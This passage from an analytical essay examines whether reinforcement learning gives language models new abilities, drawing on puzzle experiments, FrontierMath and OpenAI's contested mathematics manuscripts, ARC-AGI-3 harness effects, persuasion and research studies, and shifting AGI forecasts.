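| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The benefit appears at every size but doesn't grow steadily with size. These figures are average accuracy, so they cannot show whether the base models would have solved the same chains with more attempts.

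The arrangement of the steps also affects how hard a problem is to learn. In the game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 5 + 7. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that trained models could handle more numbers than they had seen in training, as well as unfamiliar forms of expression. The models learned balanced forms such as (a + b) × (c − d) first, and continued to struggle with forms such as a − (b × (c + d)), where the nested operations are on the right.

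#### A test with a known starting point

Abdulsalam and colleagues provide the best controlled evidence of a new method. They trained a small model from scratch on a puzzle with known rules, so they knew exactly what it had seen. One rule might let the model replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a single letter and earned a reward only if it reached the right one.

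Answers could not exceed 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time. The base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems in these groups within 16 attempts, although it had trained only on easier ones.

It did so by learning shortcuts that combined several rules, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a". These shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 rounds of training, so a short experiment would have missed them. Training the model to imitate its own successful answers worked faster at first but then stalled. This method also taught the model invalid shortcuts that happened to appear in those answers, whereas with GRPO, which compares successful answers with failed ones, the model learned to avoid them.

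The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, using circuits of logical operations. After they taught it to remove one operation at a time, it rarely solved the circuits that needed shortcuts, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 57 of 160 within 16 attempts. The researchers also tested a shortcut that the training had never required, and the model applied it in seven of nine circuits.

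In both experiments, the problems were hard because of the length limit. With longer answers, the starting models might have solved many of them one step at a time. Training therefore taught the models a new and more efficient method, which is a real ability, but the experiments did not show that the models could solve problems requiring ideas they lacked. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly finds that reinforcement learning improves a model's outputs without changing how it internally represents arithmetic errors. A model could learn new combinations of steps while its understanding of each step stayed much the same.

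### When training adds an ability

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, explains much of the disagreement by asking whether the base model, before training, can carry out the separate steps and whether it ever produces a complete solution within the number of attempts that training allows. The table applies these two questions to the experiments.

| Separate steps | Complete solutions | Expected effect | Evidence |
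|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Fairly common | Mostly sharpening | Yue and colleagues |
| Reliable | Rare, but training finds some | New combinations or methods | Yuan and colleagues; Abdulsalam and colleagues |
| Reliable | Never found during training | No gain without examples or easier tasks | Qu |
| Missing | None found | Little gain until the model learns the steps | Qu's prediction |

Qu experimented with three small models. Some could perform every step reliably but learned nothing from reinforcement learning because they never completed a whole solution. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps helped them succeed a few times, and reinforcement learning then improved them substantially. The order of training may also matter. Qu cites experiments in which applying reinforcement learning directly to partly pretrained models raised success over many attempts, whereas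 imitating examples first, as is usual, led to sharpening.

Experiments with longer training have therefore changed the dispute without settling it. Longer training can produce new methods if the tasks require them and some attempts succeed, but further practice on problems that a model already solves can reduce the range of solutions it finds over many attempts. Experiments with larger models have changed the dispute less, since the largest model tested had only 32 billion parameters. A new result from a frontier model would not show which stage of training supplied the ability unless someone also tested its base model with many attempts.

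The strongest demonstrations of new ability all come from tasks with exact scores, and all build on steps the model had already learned. Yuan and colleagues found that a model trained to combine functions could also combine skills in a different task without practicing combinations there, but only if it already knew that task's basic skills. Reinforcement learning can therefore extend a model's abilities beyond the limit set by pretraining, but the subjects in which it can do so still depend heavily on what the model already knows.

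## What frontier reasoning models show in use

Experiments on small models can isolate causes, but they provide little evidence of how broad the most capable systems' abilities have become. The models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in 2026 had far more training, and researchers have tested them on open mathematical problems, unfamiliar games, persuasion and scientific research. If these models follow the same pattern as the game agents, they should excel at tasks where a program can score the result and be much weaker at other tasks.

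### Where a program can check the answer

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025. The best model at the time solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

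The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it published a corrected set with 43 problems in Tier 4. A model gets no credit for a right answer when the answer key is wrong, so the correction explains some of the rise. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that solved all the others would have scored 58%, so most of the rise must come from better models.

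OpenAI has also tried its models on open mathematics problems. On 6 October 2026, it published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them, written largely by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. DeepMind's AlphaProof had taken up to three days on a single problem in a school competition.

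Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) assessed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI claims some success on roughly 9% of them. About 42% of the results come with a complete proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

One of these concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros that matter lie on the centre line of a strip, at 1/2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The manuscript claims that none lies above 7/8 and, by symmetry, none below 1/8. Previously, mathematicians could exclude only a narrowing sliver at the edges. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, so it is unlikely to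 mean something else. However, OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for this result, and Leech and colleagues suspect that it took far more than three hours of computing.

Other results are less secure. A manuscript on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two unconfirmed results from the same release. An error in one manuscript can invalidate others that rely on it. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct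 or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he worries most about the results without a Lean proof, which are the majority.

#### What Lean leaves unchecked

Lean checks a proof as exactly as the rules of chess determine checkmate. But it only confirms that the proof establishes a particular formal statement, and people still have to confirm that the statement matches the claim. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach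 to mathematics does not add up*.

A more serious dispute concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. In late October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory exists mathematically, which is part of another famous prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, argues that the Lean code released in November proves only a weak kind of existence. The official description of the problem excludes that kind unless the proof also establishes further properties, so the proof could be correct and still not establish what OpenAI claimed.

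The papers vary in quality. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some as AI-generated rubbish. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. One would expect training that rewards only correctness to produce correct proofs in unreadable papers. But language models write clearly about easier subjects, so OpenAI may have put little effort into the writing.

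Some of the problems were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suspect the model chose them itself. Harth expected choosing a good research question to be one of the hard judgements for these models. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this, so nobody outside the company knows how much of the choice was the model's.

Computer security also has clear scores, because a program can test whether an attack works. In testing, GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to approved customers, found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

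Great skill at mathematics and security is what the argument by precedent predicts, so these results cannot count against it.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of the argument because the model has to play games it has not seen before. It consists of simple two-dimensional puzzle games that come with no instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

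The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, first gave the games to about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished. Models score higher when they need fewer actions relative to that baseline. This is close to Chollet's idea of measuring how efficiently a system picks up a new skill, although it counts only experience in the game, not what the model learned in training.

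GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one *harness* and 99.9% with another. The harness is the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
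| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Standard harness treats every company's models the same way and lets a model keep only the notes it writes between moves. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and replaces the record of the game with a summary when the record grows too long, a process OpenAI calls *compaction*.

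OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and cut the amount it wrote to a sixth.

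Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning was switched off. That setting should have left little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the adapter's benefit probably came from a better record of the game.

The Standard score is fairer for comparing companies, while the adapter's score better predicts what OpenAI's customers will experience. Mixing them is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement for two models released within months of each other.

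Even a score of 62.7% may be higher than a typical person's. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, though Astra's score comes from a different set. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions than models even after models learned to finish the games.

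Among earlier game agents, DeepMind's AdA came closest to this, but it adapted to new tasks only within the simulated world where it had trained. Astra is a single model that also writes software and solves mathematics problems.

ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. The games are closed environments with an exact score, so success at them doesn't show that a model can do open-ended tasks such as organising a conference.

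### General models and specialist engines

A model that can learn a new puzzle game quickly may still play chess far worse than a dedicated engine. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) found in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* that general language models often made illegal moves and played without much foresight when asked to choose moves directly. They had the model write a simulator instead.

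1. The system plays a few games at random and records them.
2. A language model reads the rules and the recordings, then writes a program that computes the legal moves, the effect of each move and the winner.
3. The system checks the program against the recordings and sends any errors back to the language model to fix.
4. Tree search uses the program to look ahead and choose moves.

The researchers tested this method on ten games, including four that they had invented. In nine of the ten, it matched or beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro when Gemini chose its own moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now several generations old, and current models probably play better. The opponent was a general model, so the result does not show how either would do against specialized engines such as Stockfish or KataGo.

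The method supplies an exact simulator of each new game, which people had to provide for AlphaZero. Astra has done much the same without researchers laying out the steps. When ARC Prize let it run code during ARC-AGI-3, it wrote a route-finder for a maze game, then added programs to handle combat, predict the guards' patrols, and check its predictions against what happened.

Comparisons with specialist engines are harder to define when a model can run code, because it could download Stockfish and play as well as Stockfish does. A useful comparison would have to specify which tools the model may use and how much computation it gets per move. Even if a general model lost badly under those limits, it might still be able to build a strong player for a game that has no specialist engine.

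GPT-5.6 Sol has also beaten a randomly generated challenge in the card game *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. That was a single demonstration, and the training data could have included a great deal about the first *Slay the Spire*.

### Work that no program can mark

Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These results are contrary to the argument by precedent, which predicts weak results in persuasion because no program can check whether an argument is convincing.

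This is good evidence that superhuman performance is possible outside mathematics and programming, but much weaker evidence that training on mathematics and programming produced it. The ability could come from pretraining, which includes a great deal of persuasive writing, or from training on human preferences, which rewards answers that people like. Researchers can also measure persuasion by asking people for their opinions before and after a conversation or by counting donations, and a developer could turn those measurements into a reward.

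Scientific research gave the opposite result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

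The split between successful engineering and unsuccessful research looks like what pessimists expect, because a program can check whether code runs but not whether a study is worthwhile. However, there are only two cases. The judges knew the questions well but might have favoured their own approaches, and newer models have since replaced both models tested.

Arena compares models in everyday use by collecting votes from people who see two answers without knowing which models wrote them. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the results for 23–29 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall ranking with an Elo rating of 1,527, and the tenth model had 1,501. With that gap, the leader would win only about 54% of comparisons with the tenth. No OpenAI model was in the top ten, despite Astra's results in mathematics and puzzle games.

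Newer models did not always get higher ratings, either. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was rated 1,503, while Anthropic's much newer Claude Fable 5.2 was rated 1,502. Yet Fable 5.2 led Arena's separate ranking for building websites and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Test performance evidently rose faster than users' preference for the answers. Models may improve less on tasks that nobody can score exactly, or many users may ask questions that older models already answered well, in which case their votes could not reflect an improvement.

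Performance on professional work would be a more informative measure. OpenAI has a test for it, GDPval, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that the company reported no GDPval result for Astra. OpenAI calls Astra the best model in the world at using a computer, but even an independent test of computer use would leave out much professional work, because it would cover tasks such as filling in a form or booking a flight, whose outcomes a program can check.

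### How forecasts moved

Forecasters have changed their minds several times about how much reasoning models would achieve. The hope in early 2025 that skill in mathematics and programming would spread to less well-defined work had some basis. 80,000 Hours explains that training models to follow instructions had earlier improved their answers to almost everything users asked. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI.

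The hope that skill would spread to other kinds of task faded later that year. Reasoning models became much better at mathematics, logic and programming, but they still could not reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told 80,000 Hours that this had lengthened his forecast. He had thought the spread of skill might lead to very rapid progress, but he now considered that route more or less ruled out.

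Costs also discouraged forecasters. More than two-thirds of reasoning models' improvement seemed to come from longer thinking, which a company has to pay for every time someone asks a question. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that reinforcement learning might use computing power a millionth as efficiently as pretraining. 80,000 Hours later noted that his estimate relied on limited data from early reasoning models, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

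Opinion reversed in February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day. Both were much better than earlier models at programming and long tasks. Some researchers also told 80,000 Hours that reinforcement learning had raised the limit of what models could do. Older models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person more than about ten minutes, however long they reasoned, while newer ones could often complete tasks that would take a person several hours.

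The community forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system followed these moods, though less dramatically.

| Date of forecast | Expected arrival |
|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 |
| January 2026 | November 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | October 2032 |

The July figure comes from Metaculus's own list of questions. On the same day, the forecast for "weakly general AI", a separate question with a lower standard, was August 2028. By July, forecasters had reversed less than half of the delay they had added during 2025, though the July forecasts predate Astra's release and OpenAI's mathematical results.

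The reversal followed progress in programming, which is easy to score, and in long tasks on which developers had trained their models directly, so it is not evidence that skill had begun to spread. 80,000 Hours was also unsure whether progress had sped up, since models might just have become useful enough for many people to adopt them at once. Someone who accepts the argument by precedent could consistently have shortened their forecast in February 2026 if they thought better programming would speed up AI research.

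### Three explanations for a broad model

A frontier model may do well at an unfamiliar kind of work for at least three reasons. Its ability may have transferred from other reinforcement learning tasks, the developer may have trained it directly on that work, or it may have learned enough from pretraining. Outsiders can rarely tell which, because developers train on many domains at once and keep the mixture secret for commercial reasons. In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI credits years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which leaves all three explanations open.

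Anyone can play 25 of the ARC-AGI-3 games online, so a developer could study them and generate thousands of similar ones for training. If OpenAI did this for Astra, the model would resemble the CoinRun agents, which could handle new levels because they had practised on so many others. Astra's score is much stronger evidence of general ability if OpenAI did nothing like this, but the score alone doesn't show whether it did.

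A developer could separate the explanations with two extra measurements. Suppose it wants to know why its model is good at legal drafting. Let S be the finished model's score, S₀ the score of the pretrained model after just enough training to answer in the right form, and S₋ the score of a model that received all the reinforcement learning except the legal tasks. Then

$$S - S_0 = (S_- - S_0) + (S - S_-).$$

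The first bracket is the gain from transfer, and the second is the extra gain from direct training. S₀ is the contribution from pretraining. Here are two hypothetical models that look identical from outside.

| | S₀ | S₋ | S | Gain from transfer | Gain from direct training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 44 | 70 | 4 | 26 |
| Model B | 40 | 65 | 70 | 25 | 5 |

Model A's developer would have to build training tasks for every new profession, while Model B's developer could expect the model to gain much of the skill without them. Customers and forecasters see only the score of 70, which doesn't show this difference.

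To make this calculation, the developer would have to decide what counts as a legal task, because training on business correspondence might also teach the model to draft contracts. Pretraining data may contain answers written by other companies' models, as DeepSeek's did, so S₀ can include some of the effects of earlier reinforcement learning. A second full training run would be very expensive, though the developer could use a shorter run or a smaller model from the same family.

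Cheaper disclosures would help as well.

| What a developer could publish | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|
| The share of reinforcement learning spent on each domain, and how each was scored | Whether the model trained directly on the work in question |
| Scores before reinforcement learning, with one attempt and with many | How much of the ability was already present |
| Scores from a run with one domain left out | How much skill transferred to that domain |
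| Any training tasks modelled on a public test | Whether the test was really unfamiliar |
| All the problems attempted, including failures | How often the model succeeds, and at what |

OpenAI's release of mathematical results included the number of problems attempted, estimates of the computing used and summaries of the model's reasoning on ten problems. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems that the model failed to solve too. That would show which kinds of mathematics are still difficult for it, but explaining where its ability came from would also require details of its training.
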